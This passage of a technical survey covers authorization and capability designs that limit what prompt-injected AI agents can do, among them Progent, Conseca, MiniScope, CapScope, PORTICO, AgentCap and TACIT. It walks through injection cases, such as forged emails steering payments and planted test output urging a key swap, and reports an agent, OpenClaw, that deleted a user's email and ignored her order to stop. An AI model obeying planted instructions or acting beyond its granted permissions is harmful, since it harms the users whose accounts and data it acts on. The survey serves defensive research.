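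Uchibeke reports a larger test of fixed rules, a public contest to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. Players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) under loose rules and in none of 879 under strict rules, leaving a $5,000 prize unclaimed. But the paper describes the strict rules inconsistently. In one passage they permit transfers to listed recipients up to a limit, while in another the agent has "zero capabilities" and a limit of $0, which would make the result trivial because no transfer could have gone through. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the product.

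### Cedar and Open Policy Agent

A company with one agent can write its rules in ordinary code. A company with hundreds of tools may prefer a policy engine, which keeps the rules separate from the programs they apply to, so that security staff can read and change them in one place. The SANS and AWS guidance that Help Net Security reported in September names Cedar and Open Policy Agent as ways to enforce default deny at scale.

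AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing access rules. Its documentation describes each request in terms of a principal, an action, a resource and a context, which holds temporary details such as the time. In AWS's *Schema constraints*, an agent's refund request has the logged-in user as the principal, the refund tool as the action, the gateway as the resource and the call's arguments as the context.

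A permit rule allows the requests it matches, and a forbid rule blocks them. Cedar combines the results as follows:

1. If any forbid rule matches, deny.
2. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, allow.
3. If nothing matches, deny.

*Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for agents, notes that if the last line were "allow", every policy would permit whatever its forbid rules failed to catch, the opposite of what its author meant. AWS reports that it has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar denies by default, that forbid rules override permit rules, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. The proof covers only the engine, so a company can still write bad rules for it.

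Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, for example because the rule refers to information that the request lacks. Skipping a permit rule is safe because it removes one way to get access, but skipping a forbid rule may not be. Suppose one rule permits refunds and another forbids them for accounts with a fraud flag. If the flag is missing from a request, the forbid rule may produce an error, and Cedar then skips it and allows the refund.

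Cedar's designers chose this behaviour so that adding one faulty rule to a hundred good ones wouldn't block every request. Cedar also reports the error, so the application can still deny the request, and checking rules against a schema when someone writes them prevents many such errors. ScopeGate denies on any error, which seems better for an agent that moves money, since a late refund does less harm than one sent to a thief, which the shop may never recover. Someone writing Cedar rules can get much the same protection by putting the limit inside the permit rule, where an error leads to a denial.

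Open Policy Agent is more general. It accepts any structured data, evaluates rules written in a language called Rego and returns an answer, which the calling software must enforce. When no rule applies, the answer is "undefined" rather than false. To get a clear refusal, the policy's writer adds the line `default allow := false`.

That line does not guarantee default deny. An example policy in the documentation, which checks a network for servers that use insecure protocols, includes the line but then approves any network in which the rules detect no violation. A server whose record omits its protocols triggers no violation, so it passes. The ScopeGate prototype has the same flaw of approving whenever no rule detects a reason to refuse.

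Both engines also depend on the facts they receive. In one of AWS's examples, a rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but the model supplies that date as an argument. A steered model could give yesterday's date for an old order, and the refund would go through unless the refund tool looked up the real date. A rule about the recipient's account doesn't have this problem, because the tool pays the same account that the rule checked. Facts from the user's login are also safer, since the model can't change them.

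### Recipients that change with the task

Fixed rules suit the shop's payouts because the correct account is always the same. But an office agent that pays suppliers might have 200 approved accounts on its list. If a user asks it to pay one supplier and a forged email steers the model to another on the list, the software allows the call, because the office does pay that supplier at other times. If the user asks it to pay a new supplier, the software refuses until someone adds the account to the list.

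When tasks need different tool calls, no fixed list of allowed calls can both permit all legitimate work and limit an attacker to the calls that the current task needs. To avoid blocking legitimate work, the list must include every call needed for any task that users will bring. During any single task, an attacker can then use the listed calls that the task doesn't need. The more varied the agent's work, the more of these extra calls there are.

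Limits on payment amounts have the same problem. A limit has to allow the largest legitimate payment, so it is too high for most others. It also applies to one call at a time, so a limit of $1,000 does not prevent ten payments of $1,000. Uchibeke acknowledges this limitation in the Open Agent Passport, and Microsoft acknowledges a similar one in its toolkit for checking tool calls.

A more expressive language helps with some rules. "Refund only the customer who placed the order" compares two values that both vary, whereas ScopeGate's lists and ceilings compare a value with a constant. *Brain API* tried to express Cedar's published examples in a language limited to such constants and covered less than a quarter of them. Other rules need judgement about the meaning of text. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translated a 56-item policy for a clinical agent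 into Cedar, and four of the policy's eight sections produced no rules because they needed such judgement.

Several recent designs therefore make the decision depend on the user's request. Some, such as Progent, use a separate policy for each task. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model describes each call by choosing from fixed options, such as whether the recipient fits the request, and fixed rules use that description to decide. In *ToolFence* (2026), a model judges the call directly, with instructions to deny unclear cases. Both can distinguish the right supplier from the wrong one, but an attacker who deceives the model can get a call approved.

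*AgentCap* (2026) instead records where each value came from and refuses an argument that appears only in untrusted content. The agent can then pay an account the user typed but not one it found only in an untrusted document. The same rule blocks the payment when a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only on that bill. The policy's author could mark bills as trusted, but the agent would then also accept the account number on a forged bill.

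## Who writes the rules when every task needs different permissions?

Suppose a manager emails an employee a list of tasks, and the employee asks an agent to complete them. Until the agent opens the email, only the manager knows whether the tasks require a Slack message, a calendar entry or a payment. A fixed policy that covers every possible list permits too many actions that an attacker could exploit. If the policy is instead based only on the employee's request, it has to leave out the tools the tasks require, so the agent can read the list but can't complete anything on it.

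The missing information is in the email, but an attacker who sends messages to the mailbox may be able to influence any policy based on email.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a shift from permissions that developers set once to permissions that software narrows while the agent runs. Nobody has time to write a new policy for every request, so several of these designs have a language model write it. They differ in what the model may read and who has to accept the policy it writes.

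### A policy written before the agent reads anything

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose Conseca, a system that keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy. That model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, and "trusted context", information the developer believes an attacker can't alter. In the prototype, this included the user's name, the date, the email addresses in the mailbox, and the names of files and folders. The model writes the policy from these inputs once, before the agent starts, so the text of an email can still steer the agent but can't change the policy. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's tool calls against the policy.

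In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The policy forbids deleting email. It allows sending email if the sender field contains "alice", the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent".

These conditions are not quite right. According to the model's written explanation, the recipient must be on the work email list, but the condition accepts anyone at the company, and even an outside address whose domain begins with "work.com". A reply to an urgent email with the subject "Server down" would fail, because the subject lacks the word "urgent". Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that explanations match conditions, and suggest a simpler rule language for later versions.

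They tested the prototype on 20 tasks involving files and email, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the model, and averaged five runs:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed: allow everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed: forbid every change | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

The last column is based on a single planted email containing an instruction to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee's address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

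That exception is the to-do list problem again. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a policy based on trusted information can't specify in advance the actions that depend on other data. They give the example of a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email.

Developers can also be wrong about what to trust. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address can be long enough to contain instructions. File names can also contain instructions if the agent saves attachments under the names their senders chose.

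Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object that Conseca uses one language model to protect another from an attack that works on both. This objection is less serious than it sounds, because an attacker first needs a way to get text to the model that writes the policy. Their stronger objection is that Conseca, like a payment limit that applies to one call at a time, can't stop harm done through a series of individually permitted actions, such as flooding someone's inbox. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this too.

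### Rules that change during the task

*Progent* allows the policy to change after the agent has read something. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have revised the design since publishing it, and the May 2026 version works as follows.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of recipients or a pattern that a file path must match. Progent combines the rules much as Cedar does. Forbid rules take precedence, and a call that no rule allows is denied. After a refusal, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. By default it returns a message that gives the reason and repeats the user's original request, so the agent can try another way.

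The policy changes in a cycle:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model writes an initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The agent requests a tool call. Progent checks it against the current policy and runs or refuses it.
3. The policy-writing model decides whether this call might justify a new policy. It sees the user's request, the tools and the call, but not the result.
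4. If so, it reads the result and writes a new policy.
5. A solver compares the new policy with the current one. Progent adopts the new policy automatically if it allows no additional calls. Otherwise the change needs approval.

Withholding the result in step 3 makes it harder for an attacker to trigger an update, but it can still happen, because the model that chose the call's arguments may have already read an attacker's text. In step 4 the policy-writing model reads everything the tool returned, including any planted instructions, so the protection depends on step 5.

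Shi and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a to-do email:

| Policy | What happens | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The model writes it from the user's request | not an update |
| P2 | It adds the tools that the to-do email calls for | required |
| P3 | It restricts Slack messages to one recipient, Alice | automatic |
| P4 | It allows the same calls as P3; the agent requests an email to an attacker, and Progent refuses | automatic |
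| P5 | It again allows the same calls; the agent finishes the user's task | automatic |

Progent can block the email to the attacker without detecting the attack, because the policy in force at that point doesn't allow the email.

The difficult decision is whether to move from P1 to P2. The agent can't do the work without new tools, and the reason for adding them comes from an email. Whoever approves the change has to judge whether the list came from the manager and whether each new tool is needed for it. Progent ensures that someone or something makes these judgments, but it can't make them itself.

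### What counts as an expansion

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. Replacing *P* with a new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if every call in *A*(*P*′) is also in *A*(*P*), including when the two sets are equal. Any other change is an expansion.

For example, suppose the current policy allows Slack messages to Alice and Bob:

| Proposed recipients | Newly allowed | Classification |
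|---|---|---|
| Alice | nobody | narrowing |
| Alice, Bob | nobody | narrowing |
| Alice, Bob, Carol | Carol | expansion |
| Alice, Carol | Carol | expansion |

Replacing Bob with Carol leaves the list the same length, but it still needs approval because it allows messages to Carol that weren't allowed before. Any update that adds a permission therefore counts as an expansion, even if it removes another. Otherwise, an attacker could get a dangerous permission past the check by having the policy-writing model drop a harmless one at the same time.

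The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. For each tool, let Φ(*v*) be true when the current policy allows the argument values *v*, meaning that no forbid rule matches them and at least one allow rule does. Let Φ′(*v*) be the same for the new policy. The solver looks for values that satisfy

Φ′(*v*) and not Φ(*v*).

If no such values exist for any tool, the change is a narrowing. This check covers every possible argument, whereas testing sample calls could miss the one that matters.

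Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Between approved expansions, the sets of allowed calls satisfy

*A*(*P*⁰) ⊇ *A*(*P*¹) ⊇ *A*(*P*²) ⊇ …

so the set can shrink or stay the same, but it can't grow.

This limits changes to the policy but doesn't show that the initial policy was right. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, a user asks an agent to pay Apple but doesn't give the account number. The initial policy allows a transfer to any account, so a steered agent could pay anyone until a trusted tool returns the right number and Progent tightens the policy.

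An attacker may also be able to influence how the policy-writing model narrows a policy. If the policy allows Slack messages to everyone, planted text might lead the model to allow them only to the attacker. Progent would accept this change automatically because it permits no new calls, but the agent could then no longer message the person the user had in mind.

Developers, companies and users can add fixed rules, which Progent checks before the model-written policy. If a fixed rule forbids a call, no model-written rule can allow it. Shi and colleagues also claim that the combined policy allows only calls that the fixed rules allow. Their procedure contradicts this, because the model-written policy decides any call that no fixed rule matches. A company that wants a limit to apply to every task therefore has to write it as a prohibition, since the model-written policy could still allow a tool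 that the fixed rules leave out.

### Automatic approval

A developer can configure Progent to approve every expansion automatically. The solver still classifies each change, but the classification no longer affects which calls run. The policy-writing model can then expand the set of allowed calls up to any fixed prohibitions. Monotonic confinement still holds as stated, since software automatically approved each expansion, but it no longer constrains an attacker who can get that model to propose one.

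Shi and colleagues ran their main experiments this way to simulate a careless user. They used an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Benchmark | Attack success without a defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten agent scenarios and also tests indirect prompt injection. Task completion stayed about the same with Progent on both benchmarks. On AgentDojo, fixed rules allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, while on ASB the model wrote every rule. The earlier version of the paper reported rates of 2.2% and 7.3% with Progent, which older accounts may cite.

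Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle to tell them apart unless they knew in advance which tools to trust. Handwritten rules that included this knowledge reduced the attack success rate to zero.

They also compared different ways of handling updates on AgentDojo:

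| Handling of updates | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The initial policy never changes | 2.5% |
| Progent applies narrowings and refuses expansions | slightly below 1.0% |
| Progent accepts every update | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

The initial policy alone lowers the rate from 39.9% to 2.5%, about 96% of the total reduction. As in Conseca, the model writes this policy before it has seen any of the attacker's text. Updates lowered the rate only slightly further, partly because many AgentDojo requests state their goals clearly. These results are therefore weaker evidence for tasks like the to-do list, where the initial policy can't include the necessary tools.

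The 0% result depends on an ideal reviewer. Shi and colleagues assumed someone who never allows unrestricted use of highly sensitive tools, such as those that send money, and who rejects any malicious address. Real users may not always recognise an attack and stop it.

Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions that would need approval. That is encouraging because frequent approval requests would tire users. But the fixed rules already allowed many read-only tools, and an agent that mostly takes its instructions from emails would probably need approval more often.

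Progent also helped with models that were already more resistant to attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, it cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%, a proportional reduction similar to the one for GPT-4o.

Shi and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. Some planted text urging the policy-writing model to permit the attacker's tools, and others came from an automated search. Even with automatic approval, the attacks raised the success rate only slightly. But the developers chose these attacks themselves, and an outside team might find stronger ones.

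Villa and colleagues criticise Progent for relying on a model to ignore malicious instructions when it updates the policy. Their March 2026 paper describes the model's two steps but doesn't mention the solver, so it probably concerns an earlier version. Much of this criticism doesn't apply when a careful person reviews expansions, because with the solver a manipulated model can't enlarge the policy on its own. It still applies in full when software approves everything, as in the configuration that produced the 1.0% and 3.9% results.

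### The smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) leaves approval to the user and doesn't need a model to write rules. It builds on OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users decide whether an app may access their Google account. A service such as Gmail or Slack defines scopes, each of which lets an app perform a certain group of operations. One scope might allow reading email, while another allows reading and deleting it.

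MiniScope arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If one scope allows everything another does and more, it ranks higher. The agent submits a plan of the tool calls it intends to make, and MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. Each scope *s* has a cost, based on how many operations it allows. Let *x*ₛ be 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope then minimises

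Σ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ

under the condition that at least one selected scope allows each planned call. It needs an optimisation program for this because several scopes can allow the same operation. In Google Calendar that is true of 24 of the 37 operations.

MiniScope then prompts the user to grant any scope the agent doesn't already have. The user can refuse, or grant it once, for the current session, or permanently. When the agent makes a call, MiniScope checks it against the granted scopes and attaches the user's login, so the agent never holds the login.

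In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event. The agent gets permission to read the mailbox, but the email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent revises its plan, and MiniScope asks the user for permission to send and delete email. The user refuses, which prevents the deletion but also stops the reply the user wanted.

Zhu and colleagues compared this calculation with asking a language model to choose the scopes. Commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. Most of the commercial models' errors granted too much access. The researchers also found six real connections between AI assistants and services that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, advertised read-only features but requested permission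 to change and delete email.

The comparison treats MiniScope's answer as correct. But *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is a single best answer. Suppose a task involves reading calendar events, and two scopes allow it. One also reveals the user's settings, and the other reveals who shares the calendar. Neither scope contains the other, so least privilege alone doesn't determine which to choose. MiniScope chooses the scope with the lower cost. If the cost is a count of operations, deleting a calendar counts the same as reading its time zone. Developers can supply a different cost, but then someone has to decide how bad each operation is.

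Progent has the same problem when an update swaps one permission for another, since neither policy contains the other. It asks for approval instead of trying to rank them.

MiniScope's permissions are also much coarser than Progent's. Once the user grants a scope for sending email, the agent can write to any address. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope doesn't stop an attack that changes a call's arguments or uses another tool within the same scope. They chose broad permissions to avoid prompting users too often, but in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope still required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user.

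### Which text may fill which field

An agent may need the to-do email to write a message, but it would be dangerous to let the email determine where the message goes, which only the user should decide. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system built around this distinction.

IntentCap divides what the agent reads into four sources, and each source controls different parts of a tool call:

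- The user's request supplies the goal, the selected files, the permitted destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions, such as a company's procedure for a certain kind of job, supply the steps.
- Tool descriptions define which arguments a tool accepts and which credentials it can use.
- Tool results and files supply content.

For example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and create an issue (a bug report or task) in a named GitHub project. A model proposes a lease, a short-lived permission that lets the agent create one issue in that project and then expires. The text of the issue may come from the PDFs, but the project name must come from the user. If hidden text in a PDF leads the agent to try another project, the checker doesn't find that project's name in the user's request and refuses the call.

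The same check prevents some accidents. If the software runs the PDFs' text together and the agent mistakes a table heading for the project name, the call fails.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and the checker made no unsafe approvals. When they treated all four sources as one trusted source, it approved 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have refused. This supports keeping the sources separate, provided the system labels them correctly. The system usually labels text by where it enters, so a user's message counts as the user's intent. If the user pastes in a document, the prototype doesn't use the pasted text to choose destinations or grant approvals.

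The results come from replayed events, not from live agents under attack. Zheng and colleagues leave end-to-end attack success, delays and adaptive attacks to future work.

IntentCap also restricts tasks like the to-do list. A lease can only narrow the authority the user gave, so if the manager's email names a recipient and the employee's request doesn't, the checker should refuse the message. The paper mentions user-authorised selectors, which might allow a request such as "message the people my manager lists", but it doesn't explain how they would work. A user who authorised this would also let whoever wrote the email choose the recipients.

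## Can an agent hold capabilities instead of broad access?

An agent with broad access can name any file or account, so software has to judge each request. An agent that held capabilities could use only the resources it had references to. But a language model can't hold an unforgeable reference, because it only produces text, which anyone can copy or make up. If a capability were a secret string in the conversation, planted instructions could lead the model to email it to an attacker, who would then have the same access.

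The runtime, the software that runs the agent, has to keep the real capability. It gives the model a handle, a short label such as "h1" to put in a tool call. Operating systems treat ordinary programs the same way. When a Unix program opens a file, the system keeps the reference and gives the program a small number, such as 3. If another program uses the number 3, the system looks it up among that program's own open files and returns an error if there is no match.

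### One folder and a sub-agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to list the renewal dates in a folder of contracts. The agent passes the leases in the folder to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the work in its own conversation.

1. The runtime creates a capability to read the folder `contracts` and gives the main agent the handle h1.
2. The main agent asks the runtime to let the sub-agent read `contracts/leases`. The runtime checks that h1 covers that folder, then creates a second capability and gives the sub-agent the handle h2.
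3. The sub-agent requests a file with h2. The runtime finds h2 among the sub-agent's handles, checks that the file is in the leases folder and opens it.
4. When the task ends, the runtime deletes h1 and everything derived from it, including h2. Any later call with either handle fails.

The second step combines attenuation (making a capability that allows less than the original) with delegation (giving a capability to another party). The last step is revocation, which means withdrawing a capability that someone still holds.

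*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) defines these terms precisely enough for software to check. There, a capability is a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is a kind of effect, such as reading, and φ is a test that returns true for the arguments it allows. A capability (*e*, φ′) is no broader than (*e*, φ) if φ′(*a*) implies φ(*a*) for every argument *a*. Progent applies the same kind of test when it checks whether a new policy allows any additional calls.

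If a lease contains planted text telling the sub-agent to read the payroll, the sub-agent can't do so because it has no handle for that file. Typing the file's path or copying h1 from a message doesn't help, because the runtime searches only the sub-agent's own handles.

The model can still choose the wrong handle. If the main agent has one handle for emailing its client and another for emailing the landlord, planted text can lead it to send the client's list to the landlord. The runtime accepts the call because the handle is valid.

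### Four designs from 2026

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, which gives each sub-agent of a coding agent its own permissions. Santos-Grueiro's *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, which can withdraw a permission during a task. *AgentCap* issues a signed token for each approved call and refuses sensitive arguments that come only from untrusted content. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues present TACIT in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). The agent writes programs, and a compiler checks how they use capabilities.

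| | CapScope | PORTICO | AgentCap | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates a capability | the host software, from a model's proposal | a monitor, under a written task contract | a policy engine, for an approved call | a library, when the agent's program asks for access |
| What it names | a path to read or write, or a command | a tool, a resource and an effect | an action, a resource and a declared purpose | a folder, commands or network hosts |
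| How software checks it | against the calling agent's own list | the handle must be live and match the call | a gateway verifies the token, the agent and the remaining calls | a compiler checks the program, and the library checks paths |
| When it ends | with the session | when a trusted event closes it | after a set time or number of calls, or on revocation | when the block of code using it finishes |

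PORTICO is the closest to the folder example. CapScope has no handles. The model outputs a path and the host looks for a matching permission in that agent's list, so the name is still separate from the right to use it. Bouras and colleagues therefore call CapScope a reference monitor rather than an object-capability system. CapScope does treat each running agent as a separate subject, which Miller and colleagues found missing from access control lists. In CaMeL, "capabilities" attach authority to individual data values instead.

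The designs also differ in how much preparation they need. PORTICO needs a contract for each task that lists the initial permissions, the permissions available on request and the events that end them. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long these contracts take to write. CapScope has a model propose permissions from the user's request and the project's file names, before any agent reads the files' contents. Host software then turns the proposal into a fixed upper limit on permissions for the whole task. As with Conseca, instructions planted in a file name could influence the proposal. The CapScope tests did not cover that attack.

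### A runner and a patcher

A policy for a whole task has to allow everything any part of the task needs. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix failing login tests. A main agent delegates running the tests to a "runner" and changing the code to a "patcher". An attacker has altered a test file so that the test output includes an official-looking notice to replace a signing key in the source code. With the new key, the attacker could forge login tokens.

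The runner reads the notice and may try to make the change. A policy for the whole task would permit it, because the task requires changes to source files. Under CapScope, the runner can read and run the tests but can't write anything, so the host refuses the call.

Bouras and colleagues tested this division on five small Python repairs. They planted attacks in five places, including the project's README and its test output, and ran each combination three times under four kinds of permission. Every run used the same model, qwen3.5-flash, and the same arrangement of agents.

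| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user can do | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The most informative comparison is with one policy per task, because that policy was also fixed before any agent read the attacker's text. CapScope reduced successful attacks from 33 to 3 without completing fewer repairs. The model still requested the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so the improvement did not come from a more cautious model. Repeated requests after refusals account for some of the extra time.

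Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs occurred because the initial proposal omitted a necessary write permission. In two others, the runner requested the right change, but the main agent didn't pass it to the patcher. Five small repairs and one model are too few to show how often such failures would occur in larger projects.

### Permission and authority

Refusing the runner's write doesn't prevent the runner from affecting the source code indirectly. The runner may report the notice to the main agent, which may ask the patcher to replace the key, and the patcher is allowed to do that.

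Bouras and colleagues credit Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* with distinguishing permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do directly, while authority is everything it can bring about, including through other programs. The runner has no permission to write source files, but it has some authority over them if the main agent acts on its reports.

Authority can also exceed permission when an agent uses an ordinary tool. The runner may start pytest, which runs Python tests. Pytest loads the project's own code, which can then do anything the operating system allows. CapScope checks the command that starts pytest but not what the code does afterwards. Its command rules also permit search programs such as grep, which may read files outside the folders the agent can open with its reading tool.

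All three successful attacks on CapScope came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the software loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can still succeed. The main agent may give a sub-agent more access than its job needs, or planted text may influence the job description so that the software grants what the attacker wants. The ceiling limits both, but it still allows writing to source files for any task that changes source code.

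A designer therefore needs to know what each agent may do and which agents can influence one another. A sub-agent that returns only "passed" or "failed" has much less authority over the patcher than one that returns a page of text.

### Withdrawing access during a task

An agent may keep a permission that it needed half an hour ago but no longer needs. Santos-Grueiro calls this lingering authority, and illustrates it with an agent adding a timeout setting to a program. The agent starts with access to one source file and its tests, and the contract makes a second source file available on request.

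When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO creates handles for reading and changing it. The agent makes its change and runs the tests. When the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handles before the agent's next call and rejects any later attempt to use them. The test result comes from a process that the monitor itself started. The model's own statement that it has finished has no effect, so planted text can't extend or end a grant by imitating one.

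To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same points but never withdrew them. In ten runs, both versions completed the task. When each run then tried to reuse the old access, PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed it. In six further cases, an old handle allowed a forbidden change only in the version without revocation.

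These results follow almost directly from the design, since the comparison version keeps every handle live. They confirm that the software works but don't show how often an agent would misuse old access. Santos-Grueiro likewise presents the tests with a live model as targeted checks, not estimates of how often attacks succeed.

On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, an agent limited to its initial permissions completed 21%. Letting it request more raised this to 87%, compared with 97% under a fixed list that exposed more files from the start. In a supplementary test on real software projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while a version that never withdrew access succeeded in all 42. Some contracts ended access too soon, and some models didn't request it again.

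Hiding old handles from the model may also reduce wasted requests, but the evidence is mixed. In one group of tasks, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden requests, compared with 84 when the model saw a broader menu under the same rules. In another group, PORTICO blocked 48, compared with 39 with the broader menu.

### Tokens for single calls

AgentCap gives access for seconds rather than for a whole task. In its sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The policy engine signs the token, so a gateway in front of the tool can detect a forged or altered one. The gateway also checks which agent presents the token, so another agent can't use a copy.

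Short-lived capabilities don't stop an attacker who acts before they expire. In one of *AgentCap*'s controlled scenarios, a system that enforced only time and call limits let through eight calls before the budget ran out. The full design blocked all three malicious calls there and completed the intended work.

An agent can delegate its token to a sub-agent in the same session. Let *b* be the number of calls allowed, *t* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations permitted. The new token must satisfy

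*b*′ ≤ *b*, *t*′ ≤ *t* and *d*′ < *d*.

The last condition limits the length of the chain. The action and resource must stay the same, so AgentCap can't narrow access from `contracts` to `contracts/leases` during delegation. CapScope can, because it compares paths. In two small scenarios, AgentCap refused all nine attempts to widen delegated access or reuse it in another session.

Revocation depends partly on a trust score from 0 to 1. Each agent starts at 0.8, and each refused or otherwise suspicious call multiplies the score by 0.7. Three such calls in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The agent loses permission to write after the second and all its tokens after the third. Each normal call raises the score by 1% of the gap between it and 1.

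This limits an attacker's attempts, but it also lets an attacker disable an agent by planting text that makes it request three forbidden calls. Recovery is also slow. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, and after one refusal the agent would need 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8, since 0.44 × 0.99^79 is just under 0.2.

On AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark of indirect injections, AgentCap produced these results:

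| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

Each figure comes from one run through 949 attacks on AgentDojo or 1,054 on InjecAgent. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies by hand from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, then froze them before testing. A company would rarely know its users' requests that well in advance. The results also don't separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of checking where arguments came from, and that check directly targets the benchmarks' attacks.

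Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy didn't protect the argument the attacker chose, or because nobody had marked a field as untrusted. Others only tried to make the model give a certain reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

### Capabilities checked before a program runs

TACIT applies capabilities inside the programs an agent writes. The agent submits Scala code instead of making one tool call at a time. To read files, the code calls a library to get access to a folder. The library creates a capability and passes it to one block of the program, and the capability stops working when that block finishes.

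A program could keep access by returning a function that reads a file later. Scala's compiler can prevent this because it records which capabilities each value contains. It finds the file capability inside the returned function and rejects the program before it runs. The library still checks each path at run time and refuses files outside the folder.

The same technique can let an agent work with data it isn't allowed to see. The library puts a secret file's contents in a wrapper, and the agent can process them only with functions that contain no capabilities. These functions can search or shorten the text but can't write it to a file or send it over the network. If the agent prints the result, the user sees the text but the agent sees only a row of asterisks. To summarize the text, the program can call a separate trusted model, whose answer stays in the wrapper.

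Odersky and colleagues tested this on a sample software project with a folder of secrets. They ran 120 combinations of user tasks and planted attacks, plus 11 tasks in which the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret in any of the 131 trials. Without it, Claude revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Claude resisted all 120 planted attacks even without the wrapper, so the wrapper's measured benefit for Claude was limited to tasks in which the user asked for secrets.

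Writing Scala didn't make the agents much less capable. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7%, down from 43.3%. When Odersky and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to the system, TACIT blocked all but one injection.

The compiler can't check whether a program does what the user wants, so a program that writes false figures to a permitted file still passes. It also doesn't check programs that the agent starts outside Scala, and an agent could leak a little information through how long a calculation takes. Odersky and colleagues say the restricted form of Scala still needs a formal argument that it delivers the promised safety. They expect the method to extend to sub-agents, with the compiler enforcing each one's share of access, but leave a full test to future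 work.

### When software summarises the conversation

Some permissions exist only as instructions in a conversation. Willison quotes Summer Yue, who asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the conversation, and by her account it lost the instruction to wait. The agent began clearing her email and continued after she told it to stop. If the runtime had given the agent only a capability to read email, it could not have deleted anything, even after the instruction was lost.

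A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation approaches the limit, a model writes a summary to replace the earlier messages. This is called compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), Fei, Fei and colleagues examined how compaction affects permissions. They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as though it were a message from the user.

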